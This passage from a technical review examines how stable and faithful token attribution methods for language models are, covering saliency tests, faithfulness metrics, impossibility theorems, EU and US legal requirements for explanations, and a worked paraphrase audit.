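The same reasoning applies to exact Shapley values. If a model gives the same output for two wordings and for every matching pair of their fragments, all their leave-one-out scores and Shapley values must agree. A change in an exact score therefore means that the model gives different outputs for the full wordings or for at least one pair of fragments. LIME and KernelSHAP scores can also change because of sampling error.

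### Changes that only the method can explain

Sometimes the instability clearly comes from the method. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network to classify images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. A different constant in its first layer cancels the shift, so the two networks have the same weights, gradients and outputs for every image. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero each still gave different explanations for the two networks.

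For example, the function $3x$ at $x=2$ has an output of 6 and a gradient-times-input score of 6. If the input is shifted down by 1 and the function becomes $3x+3$ to compensate, the output at $x=1$ is still 6, but the score is 3. Integrated gradients gave the same attributions after an input shift when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data, because that value shifted with the images. With a checkerboard shift, the attributions changed even with this baseline.

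BERT and GPT-2 add a word vector and a position vector to form each token's embedding. Adding a fixed vector to every word vector and subtracting it from every position vector therefore leaves all the model's predictions unchanged, but it changes the scores an analyst gets by multiplying the gradient by the word vector.

These examples compare two networks on the same content. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, set a matching requirement for one network and two inputs. If a model's output is exactly the same however one reorders any input, each score should move with its feature:

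$$e(\rho x)=\rho\,e(x)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the list of scores and $\rho$ is the reordering. They measure violations by the average cosine similarity between the two sides. In one example, the model gave a transformed picture of a T-shirt exactly the same predicted probability as the original, but an explanation method related to Shapley values highlighted different parts of the picture.

A text classifier that only counts words meets this condition, so any change in its attributions after a shuffle comes from the attribution method. Leave-one-out would pass this test, because deleting "dull" leaves the same word counts in any order. A transformer that encodes positions does not meet the condition, because its outputs for the fragments may differ even when a shuffle leaves its output for the full text unchanged.

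Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, try to correct for changes in the model by measuring them. They argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour does, and they divide one change by the other:

$$\mathrm{RRS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\big\|(e_x-e_{x'})/e_x\big\|}{\max\big(\|(L_x-L_{x'})/L_x\|,\;\epsilon\big)}$$

$L_x$ is the list of activations in one layer of the network, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A high value means the explanation changed much more than the activations did. In tests on credit, bail and income data, SmoothGrad was the most stable of seven methods.

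This ratio has its own problems on text. It uses percentage changes, so a score's rise from 0.001 to 0.003 (200%) counts as a larger change than a fall from 0.50 to 0.25 (50%). Activations can also change when the reasoning doesn't, since synonyms have different embeddings. A second version of the measure divides by the change in the logits. If a paraphrase doesn't change the logits, the divisor shrinks to $\epsilon$, so this version penalises an explanation most heavily when the model reaches the same output from different words.

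### A password hidden in a long text

Another approach is to design a task so that the relevant tokens are obvious in advance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, adapted the needle-in-a-haystack test, which normally measures whether a model can find a fact in a long text. Their prompts contain a short system prompt, a long passage about unrelated matters, and a sentence within it that gives "Yin" as the password to an invented place. A question about the password comes at the end. After checking that the model answers correctly, they compute attributions for the token "Yin" and measure the hit ratio:

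$$\text{hit ratio}=\frac{\text{scores of system prompt, password sentence and question}}{\text{scores of all tokens}}$$

They tested seven existing methods, mainly on Llama 2 7B, with the password sentence at different depths in the text. The table gives results for six of these methods and for their own, ABO. TDD tracks how each token shifts the model's predictions over the vocabulary. AtMan turns down the attention to one token at a time. AT2 learns from removal experiments how much weight to give each part of the attention mechanism.

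| Method | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.5% | 3.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 8.2% | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| TDD | 15.6% | 10.8% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 14.8% | 9.9% | 5.2% |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 18.3% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
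| ABO | 41.8% | 31.7% | 25.5% | 18.8% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues extended the test to 10,000 tokens on Mistral 7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. AT2, the best existing method, had hit ratios of 5.6% and 5.0%, so about 95% of the total score went to irrelevant text. They conclude that widely used attribution methods can be "actively misleading" for long prompts.

### What the hit ratio measures

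The hit ratio adds up scores and ignores how the tokens rank. Suppose 50 relevant tokens score 1 each and 4,000 distractors score 0.02 each. The totals are 50 and 80, so the hit ratio is 38%, although every relevant token scores fifty times as high as every distractor. With 10,000 distractors and the same scores per token, the ratio falls to 20%.

Comparing a method's hit ratio with the ratio that equal scores for all tokens would give corrects for text length. On Mistral, AT2's hit ratio fell from 20.4% at 1,000 tokens to 5.6% at 10,000, but the equal-score ratio fell proportionally more, from 7.2% to 0.72%. AT2 went from 2.8 times the equal-score ratio to 7.8 times. The average relevant token scored about 3 times as high as the average distractor in the shorter texts and about 8 times as high in the longer ones, so by this comparison AT2 became better at separating them. The gradient norm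 stayed between 1.3 and 1.7 times the equal-score ratio, a poor result at any length.

The measure also counts the whole system prompt as relevant, so a method that gave all its credit to "You are a helpful AI chat bot" would have a hit ratio of 100% without giving any to the password. Counting how many tokens of the password sentence rank near the top would avoid both problems. Pan and colleagues used this kind of measure for their variable-tracking tasks.

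Zhang, Wang and colleagues assume that the distractors have no causal influence on the output. But distractors may affect the password's probability, which is what the attribution explains, even though they don't determine which password the model gives. For example, thousands of extra tokens can draw attention away from the password. Distractors also determine the position of the password sentence, which affects the models' output. When the researchers put three contradictory passwords in one text, the models consistently favoured the first.

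Many of the high-scoring distractors were function words and punctuation. Some of these may be attention sinks, which can affect the output, so some of the attribution that seems misplaced could be faithful. Replacing the distractor passage with another of the same length, or removing parts of it, would show how much the probability of "Yin" depends on the passage, but the paper reports no such measurement.

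Another experiment in the paper suggests the rankings were more useful than the hit ratios imply. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured Qwen3-14B's accuracy. With half the tokens removed, accuracy was 81.2% under AT2, 79.6% under the gradient norm and 45.5% under equal scores. With 90% removed, accuracy was highest under ABO, at 65.1%, compared with 56.0% under AT2, 41.0% under the gradient norm and 3.6% under equal scores.

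### Attention Bias Optimization

ABO stands for Attention Bias Optimization. It came out of the experiment with contradictory passwords, in which artificially increasing the attention to the second password sentence eventually made the model give that password. ABO adds a number $\alpha_i$ to the raw attention weight of each input token $i$, the same in every layer, and adjusts these numbers to minimise

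$$-\log p_\alpha(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_i\sigma(\alpha_i)$$

The first term rewards a higher probability for the output token $y$. The second penalises extra attention, where $\sigma$ maps each $\alpha_i$ into the range from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Tokens whose extra attention helps most get the highest values, which serve as their scores.

ABO had the highest hit ratio in every test, though at 10,000 tokens about 85% of its total attribution still went to distractors. The penalty pushes low scores towards zero, which raises the hit ratio even when the ranking stays the same. ABO also measures which tokens could support the answer if the model attended to them more. A second copy of the password sentence might therefore score highly even if the output did not depend on it.

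ABO's scores may not be very repeatable either. Lowering every $\alpha_i$ by the same amount leaves all the attention weights unchanged but reduces the penalty, so the formula has no minimum and the result depends on when the optimisation stops. It starts from random values and stops after at most 200 steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores vary between runs, so a paraphrase test of ABO would need the same rerun control as a test of LIME.

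### Preferences for certain words and places

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) measured lexical and position bias on data with no pattern to learn. They generated 20-token texts from a few words or punctuation marks in random order and gave each a random label. They fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 8,000 such texts, with ten random seeds. As expected, the models classified new texts no better than chance.

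They then recorded which token ranked first under each of six methods. If no position were favored, each of the 20 positions should hold the top token in about 5% of the texts. They measured how far the results were from this even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. The table gives averages over the six methods.

| Tokens in the texts | Position bias, BERT | Position bias, ModernBERT | Lexical bias, BERT | Lexical bias, ModernBERT |
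|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stop | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stop, comma | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Punctuation marks, each used once | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT had the lower position bias and BERT the lower lexical bias, which Kamp and colleagues describe as a trade-off. This pattern may be a coincidence, because they compared only two models, which differ in size, training data and position encoding. Plain gradients had the strongest position bias in most tests. In the test on full stops and commas with ModernBERT, their distance was 0.66, and the first token of the text ranked highest far more often than any other.

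Kamp and colleagues argue that the methods must introduce some of this bias, because they disagree about the same trained model. But exact methods can also disagree, because they can measure different properties of a model, as gradients and leave-one-out do. The comparison with an even spread also assumes that a model which has learned nothing useful is equally sensitive to every token position. A model trained on random labels may respond more strongly to the first token than to the tenth, in which case an uneven spread would be faithful.

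A second experiment used texts made of three real sentences, arranged in all six possible orders. In each text, either all three sentences described a cause and its effect or none did. The models classified these texts almost perfectly. If the same sentence were the most influential in every order, the top token should fall equally often in the first, second and third sentence. For BERT, it fell somewhat more often in the third, especially in texts without causal statements.

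Position bias in an attribution method can change the top-scoring word when words are reordered, even if the model treats each word the same way in both orders. Suppose a method adds 0.10 to the score of whichever word comes first, and the true contributions are 0.30 for "dull" and 0.25 for "slow". In "dull and slow", "dull" scores 0.40 and "slow" scores 0.25. In "slow and dull", "slow" scores 0.35 and "dull" scores 0.30.

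The same bias can make a method look stable if a study matches words by position. Lexical bias matters when an edit adds or removes a favoured token. For example, splitting one sentence into two adds a full stop, which a method biased towards full stops may highlight.

### Faithfulness tests that reward the wrong thing

Stability cannot prove that a method is faithful, and direct tests of faithfulness can also mislead. Most of these tests remove the highest-scoring tokens and measure how much the output changes (comprehensiveness), or keep only those tokens and measure how much of the output survives (sufficiency). According to Jacovi and Goldberg, such tests rely on a Linearity Assumption, under which the parts of an input contribute independently. If an input contains both "dull" and "tedious", removing only "dull" may barely change the output, which would wrongly suggest that "dull" is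 irrelevant. The tests also failed to single out plain gradients when Kamp and colleagues used artificial data. All the methods scored close to zero because the models had learned nothing that removing tokens could disturb.

Ju and colleagues point out that a removal test is itself an attribution method. If it removes one word by deletion, it computes exactly the leave-one-out score, so leave-one-out is bound to win. They compared leave-one-out with two other methods on BERT. Marg averages over the words that could plausibly replace a given word, and HEDGE scores spans of text by blanking out the words around them. The winner depended on how the test altered the text (higher scores are better):

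| Alteration used by the test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete high-scoring words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace them with plausible words | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Blank out low-scoring words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Altered texts can also be so unnatural that the test measures the model's response to nonsense. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested the 2-billion-parameter decoder Gemma, counting an altered text as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. When they altered the words with the highest leave-one-out scores, 33% of the texts were abnormal for the instruction-tuned version after deletion and 93% after replacement with a mask token. For a version fine-tuned on the task, neither figure was above 3%, though fine-tuning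 makes a model less sensitive to unnatural language.

They instead have a second language model, the editor, rewrite the high-scoring words so that the predicted label changes. They mask the top 10% of tokens, ask the editor to fill the gaps, and mask more until the label flips or half the tokens have been replaced. The fewer tokens it takes to flip the label, the better the attribution. With three editors, at most 11% of the rewritten texts in the same comparison were abnormal, and the rankings of the attribution methods were similar across editors. Deletion, mask tokens and other crude replacements produced inconsistent rankings for the instruction-tuned model.

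On the fine-tuned model and SST-2, the gradient norm required masking 32% to 36% of the tokens, compared with 44% to 46% for random scores. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP did no better than random scores. But integrated gradients used only five steps along its path, so its result may reflect numerical error more than the method's potential. On news items with the instruction-tuned model, no method consistently beat random scores. An editor may also flip a label by inserting a negation into any gap, and such a flip is weak evidence about the words that were masked.

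Score size can also distort a test, as it does with the hit ratio. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines "soft" tests, which keep each token with a probability equal to its score. If one method gives four words the scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them half those scores, both rank the words identically. But the first keeps two words on average and the second keeps one, so the first preserves more of the output and looks more faithful.

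On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while gradient methods kept about 20. Random scores had a sufficiency of 0.132, which was higher than the sufficiency of six of the seven attribution methods. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, scored higher, with a sufficiency of 0.138 and 62 words kept.

To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

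$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

In the four-word example, a power of about 2.4 lowers the first method's average from 0.50 to 0.25, the same as the second's. They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results.

After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral. They did better on comprehensiveness, where they beat three of the eight attribution methods on average for Llama and all eight for Mistral on SST-2. In general, the attribution methods outperformed random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the tokens. Huang and Chan cannot say whether this is because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order or because the models need most of the text to do the task.

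## Using attributions to justify or audit outputs

People usually read an attribution to answer a more specific question than whether the method is faithful in general. A rejected applicant wants to know the reason for the decision, while a compliance officer wants to know whether the model relied on the applicant's sex. A researcher wants to know which document an answer came from, and a developer wants to know which instruction in a prompt is causing a problem. Instability affects each of these uses differently.

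### Four uses

Someone who receives a reason for a decision normally cannot rerun the explanation. Two applicants who describe the same work history in different words may get different reasons for the same outcome, and so may one applicant who corrects a typo and resubmits the form. Changes due to wording, set-up and sampling all do harm, though the effects of some are easy to reduce. If "gap" scores 0.21 and "temporary" 0.20, the company can give both as reasons, so the applicant sees the same reasons even if an edit reverses their order. But the applicant will also act on the reason, perhaps by explaining the gap in a new application, and even a perfectly stable reason is no help if that explanation would leave the decision unchanged.

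When an auditor checks whether a model relies on a protected characteristic, or on a spurious cue such as a hospital's name in a diagnosis model, the serious mistake is to miss that reliance. Suppose a CV contains both "she" and "women's chess club", and the model marks the applicant down if it finds either. Removing one leaves the other, so both have a leave-one-out score of 0, as "dull" and "tedious" did. In a version of the CV without "she", "women's chess club" gets the full score. The instability is useful here because it reveals a cue that a single explanation would have missed. The auditor should look at the most extreme score a cue reaches in any version, not at its average. A direct test is to change all the cues together, to "he" and "men's chess club", and compare the outputs across many CVs.

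When an analyst traces an answer to a source, the ranking of the passages has to stay the same if they are reordered or duplicates are added. Changes in the ranking of words within a passage hardly matter. If two retrieved articles contain the same sentence, removing either one may change nothing, so both look irrelevant. The analyst also has to avoid attributing the answer to its own earlier words. To test the result, the analyst can change a date from 1987 to 1978 in every passage that mentions it. If the model still answers "1987", it may have learned the date in training, in which case the original passage supports the answer but isn't its source.

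A developer debugging a prompt can tolerate the most instability, because it is easy to test an attribution by editing the prompt and running it again. A misleading attribution wastes a few minutes. The larger risk is that an instruction matters for the input under study but not for others, so the developer needs to try the edit on a range of inputs.

### What Shapley values and integrated gradients cannot guarantee

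Three of these uses involve predicting what the model would do if part of the input were different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that Shapley values and integrated gradients do not in general support such predictions.

They treat the reader of an attribution as someone choosing between two hypotheses about a model, for example that raising a feature raises the output and that raising it lowers the output. The reader sees only the scores. Specificity is the probability that the reader correctly keeps the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it in favour of the second. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem is

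$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A reader who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The theorem has conditions on the method, the feature and the model:

- The method is complete, so the scores add up to the difference from the baseline, and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have had alone.
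- The feature can take a range of values around its present one, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple, piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this condition.

A made-up example with one feature, $x$, shows how the proof works. The baseline is $x=0$ and the input is $x=1$. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 0.5. Model B's output rises from 0 to 0.8 at $x=0.7$, then falls to 0.5 at $x=1$. Completeness requires a score of 0.5 for both models, but increasing $x$ slightly from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any desired score, one can change the model elsewhere so that it has both.

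Text only partly meets the theorem's conditions. The entries of an embedding vary continuously, as the theorem requires for integrated gradients. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the proof also extends to discrete features with more than a few values, but a feature that records whether a word is present has only two. Shapley values for words still fail in a similar way. Each word scores 1/2 in both "dull and tedious" and "not good", but deleting one word changes the output only in "not good". A reader therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether deleting a word would change the output.

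A negative score for "gap" therefore does not establish that removing the gap would help a rejected applicant, and a score of zero does not assure an auditor that a protected cue had no effect on the output. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' measured survival. The theorem shows that this inference requires further assumptions.

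This is a worst-case result, so it leaves open how often attributions mislead in real models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a simple family of curves, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn at random, the score has the wrong sign in between 25% and 50% of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all tests of whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the model was sensitive to that feature. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. The experiments did not include text, so the size of the problem for language models is unknown.

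Gradients and leave-one-out scores are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them. A gradient reliably predicts only the effect of a small enough change in an embedding, and a leave-one-out score reliably gives only the effect of deleting one word from this text. The CV example shows that these effects may reveal little about how the model uses a cue.

### Attributions as suggestions for experiments

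Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. For a model whose output changes at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, they give the chance of detecting an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$ after $n$ evaluations:

$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With $L=1$, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92%. But the number of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and is estimated at roughly 20,000 for ten features.

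The best argument for keeping imperfect attributions is that they can reduce the number of experiments needed. A 300-word prompt contains 44,850 pairs of words, too many to test in practice, but the ten highest-scoring words form only 45 pairs. If the attribution is better than chance at picking words that matter, it saves a great deal of work, and the experiments filter out its mistakes. There is some evidence that attributions are better than chance. For example, integrated gradients rankings usually beat random order in Nguyen's deletion tests on OLMoE.

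The argument covers false alarms but not omissions. An experiment will find no effect for a word that the attribution wrongly highlights, but nobody will test a word that matters if its score is low. An analyst can reduce this risk by pooling the top words from several paraphrases and from two different methods. When the attributions disagree, the pooled list contains more candidates to test. Names, pronouns and other cues whose influence would be unlawful or embarrassing belong on the list whatever their scores.

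Each replacement experiment tests only one contrast. Replacing "women's chess club" with "men's chess club" tests for a difference between the two, but not for a penalty on anyone who mentions a single-sex club, so trying several natural replacements is safer than relying on one.

### What the law requires of an explanation

Zhang and colleagues write that under the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must give explanations that are "consistent and auditable". They conclude that encoders may fall short, because the word they ranked highest changed in nearly half of the edited texts. They cite the Act without naming an article, and the two articles that deal most directly with explanations contain no such requirement.

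The European Commission's *Article 13* page, which has the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, sets out a provider's obligations to deployers, the organisations that use its system. The system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Its instructions must describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The article mentions robustness in connection with accuracy and cybersecurity, but it does not require token attributions or require an explanation to stay the same when the wording changes.

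Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for hiring and credit scoring. The critical infrastructure systems on that list are exempt. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

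A token attribution can be only part of such an answer, because it explains a model's output, while Article 86 concerns a decision that a person at the company may have made after weighing other things. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. On that reading, a reason that changes with a typo would be hard to defend as meaningful, but a stable, false reason would fail the same test. This is an argument about how to interpret the article.

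The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 regulation amending the EU AI Act (text on EUR-Lex), makes Article 13 apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

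Article 86 was not postponed, so it has applied since 2 August 2026 under the general rule on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right before then.

US credit law is more specific about reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people to the specific principal reasons when a lender turns them down. Telling them only that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, the lender may not leave out a principal one, and listing more than four is unlikely to help. If the lender relied on a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered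 it, normally no more than four.

Regulation B does not prescribe a way of choosing the reasons. The commentary accepts comparing the applicant's points with the average of applicants who just passed or with the average of all applicants, and these two baselines can produce different reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for length of employment. Applicants who just passed average 30 and 22, so the largest shortfall is in employment, 12 points against 10. All applicants average 38 and 24, so the largest shortfall is in income, 18 points against 14.

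The US rules therefore allow reasons to vary with a reasonable choice of baseline, but the reasons must be true. If a lender's stated reason changed after a spelling correction, the lender would not break an express rule on consistency, though it might struggle to show that either reason was a principal one. Sampling error is even harder to excuse, because the lender could remove most of it by taking more samples.

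### A paraphrase audit

*Veridical Data Science* (2020), by Bin Yu and Karl Kumbier, sets out Yu's three principles for checking whether a data analysis deserves trust. Predictability means that a result should correctly predict something outside the data that produced it. Computability means that the calculation should be feasible and that others should be able to repeat it. Stability means that the conclusion should survive reasonable changes to the data and to the analyst's choices. Yu and Kumbier also ask analysts to record those choices and the reasons for them.

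For an attribution, the paraphrases test stability and an experiment on the model tests predictability. An audit on these lines could have six steps:

1. Write down the claim under test, then fix the target score, the attribution method, the tokens that may receive scores and the rule for matching words between versions.
2. Generate paraphrases, and have people who have not seen the attributions reject any that change the meaning.
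3. Keep the paraphrases for which the model gives the same output, within a stated tolerance for its probability, and report how many failed.
4. Run the method repeatedly on the original text to measure its sampling error.
5. Report how often the explanation stayed the same, with an interval for the uncertainty.
6. Change the supposedly important part of the text and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

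If the model generates a new answer each time, step 3 must compare groups of answers, as in Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis. The audit should also repeat step 5 with a second baseline or target score, because Yu's principle applies as much to the analyst's choices as to the wording.

Suppose a housing company's model marks the message "There is a leaking pipe above the bedroom ceiling" as urgent, and "leaking" has the highest leave-one-out score. An auditor generates 30 paraphrases, and readers reject four because the meaning has changed. Of the other 26, six get a different label or a clearly different probability, which shows that harmless rewording can change the model's output. In the remaining 20, "leaking" or its counterpart ranks first 14 times and "ceiling" ranks first six times.

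The survival rate is 70%, but 20 paraphrases are few. The Wilson interval is a standard way of expressing the uncertainty in a proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ cases. With $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 14 out of 20, the formula gives an interval of 48% to 85%, so the auditor cannot rule out that "leaking" keeps its place in only half of such paraphrases. With 56 out of 80, the rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to 59% to 79%. The formula assumes that the paraphrases are independent. If one language model wrote all 20 and many are nearly alike, the true uncertainty is larger, and the result may not apply to the way tenants write.

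Leave-one-out gives the same scores on every run, so the six changes come from the wording. With LIME, they might come from variation between runs instead. If "leaking" ranked first in 18 of 20 reruns on the original message, the drop to 14 of 20 with paraphrasing could be due to chance. A drop at least this large would occur about 12% of the time even if paraphrasing had no effect.

The auditor then replaces "leaking" or its counterpart with "noisy" in all 20 paraphrases. Suppose the label changes in 18 of them, including five of the six in which "ceiling" ranked first. This is good support for the claim that the model treats the message as urgent because of the leak, even though the top word was unstable, but not for the claim that "leaking" was the most influential word. If the label had changed in only three cases, the explanation would have been misleading however often "leaking" ranked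 first. The auditor can also make a control replacement, such as "kitchen" for "bedroom", to measure how often an irrelevant edit of the same size changes the label.

If each version has nine words, auditing the original and 20 paraphrases with leave-one-out takes only 210 model calls. LIME with 1,500 samples would take 60,000 calls for 20 reruns and 20 paraphrases. The developer should not be the only one to run the audit, because a developer could choose altered texts that conceal unwanted behaviour. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests having a separate party compute the explanations. Removal methods make this possible because they only require querying the model.

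### Scoring sentences instead of tokens

Another way to get steadier explanations is to score larger pieces of text. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared KernelSHAP scores for tokens and sentences in film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, using BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both. They ran the method ten times on each text and measured the Jaccard overlap between runs in the top 25% of units. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the typical overlap was 12 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens.

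Much of this gain probably comes from having fewer units. Zafar and colleagues used at least 2,048 subsets per explanation. A text of ten sentences has only 1,024 subsets, so the calculation can include all of them, which eliminates sampling error. A text of 200 tokens has more subsets than any computer could try. When the researchers instead computed token scores and added them up by sentence, the sentence scores often varied more between runs than the token scores did. The method therefore has to keep or remove each sentence as a unit, not just highlight whole sentences after scoring tokens.

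The other tests compared trained models. After retraining from a different random start, sentence rankings agreed better than token rankings on the reviews and medical abstracts, but token rankings agreed better on the Wikipedia articles for all four models. None of the tests used paraphrased inputs.

Zafar and colleagues also asked crowd workers to label texts with no highlights, with highlighted words or with highlighted sentences.

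| Highlights | Accuracy, film reviews | Accuracy, Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Words | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 0.65 |

People's accuracy with sentence-level and token-level explanations did not differ significantly on either dataset after correction for multiple comparisons, although the paper describes sentences as significantly more effective. On the film reviews, people did best without any explanation. The task was also to find the correct label, which does not measure whether someone understands why the model chose its label.

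Monteiro Paes and colleagues apply the same idea to generated text. Their method, MExGen, first scores large units, such as sentences, by removing them. It then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those. For a document of 20 sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out on every word takes 401 model calls, while scoring the sentences and then splitting the top two takes at most 79. Users can exclude system prompts and template text from scoring.

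MExGen can score units of the input with leave-one-out, a version of LIME that removes only a few units at a time, or a local version of Shapley values. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested these on summarization and question answering by removing the highest-scoring units, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how far the output score fell. MExGen did better than Partition SHAP in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. With Llama 3 8B on questions about short passages, MExGen scored 55 to 57 and Partition SHAP scored 38.5. Leave-one-out usually scored slightly lower than the other two versions of MExGen.

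They also asked language models to rank the parts of the text that had mattered for the models' summaries. For the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 on short news summaries, these rankings scored 9.5, compared with about 19 for MExGen. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, on another news dataset, where its rankings scored 13.5 and MExGen scored 14.1. A chatbot's own account of which passages it used is therefore not a safe replacement for removal tests.

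Using larger units does not remove the instability that comes from the choice of target score. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained the same outputs using log-probability and five measures of textual similarity, the log-probability rankings correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58 with the others. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought explanations based on one similarity measure, BERTScore, were more faithful than those based on log-probability, and 35% thought the opposite. The automated tests had favoured log-probability as the more general choice. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that the survey measured perceived faithfulness, which may differ from actual faithfulness.

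The main MExGen experiments do not test paraphrases, so it is unknown whether the method is more stable under rewording. Greater stability is plausible at the sentence level, since swapping a synonym leaves the units in place and may barely change the sentence's total effect. But the step that splits sentences could make the attributions less stable. If two sentences score 0.31 and 0.30 and the method splits only one, a small edit can change which sentence gets word-level scores. A paraphrase that merges or divides sentences also changes the units themselves.

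Sentence scores lose detail that some uses need. In "She managed a team of twelve", a high score could come from the management experience or from "she", and an auditor looking for sex discrimination needs to know which. In "The plot is clever but the acting is dreadful", opposite effects can cancel, leaving a score near zero for a sentence that contains the two strongest words in the review. A one-sentence message gets only one score, for the whole message. Sentence scores work well for tracing sources in long documents, where the reader mainly needs to know where to look. An auditor looking for a cue to a protected characteristic still has to test individual words by changing them.
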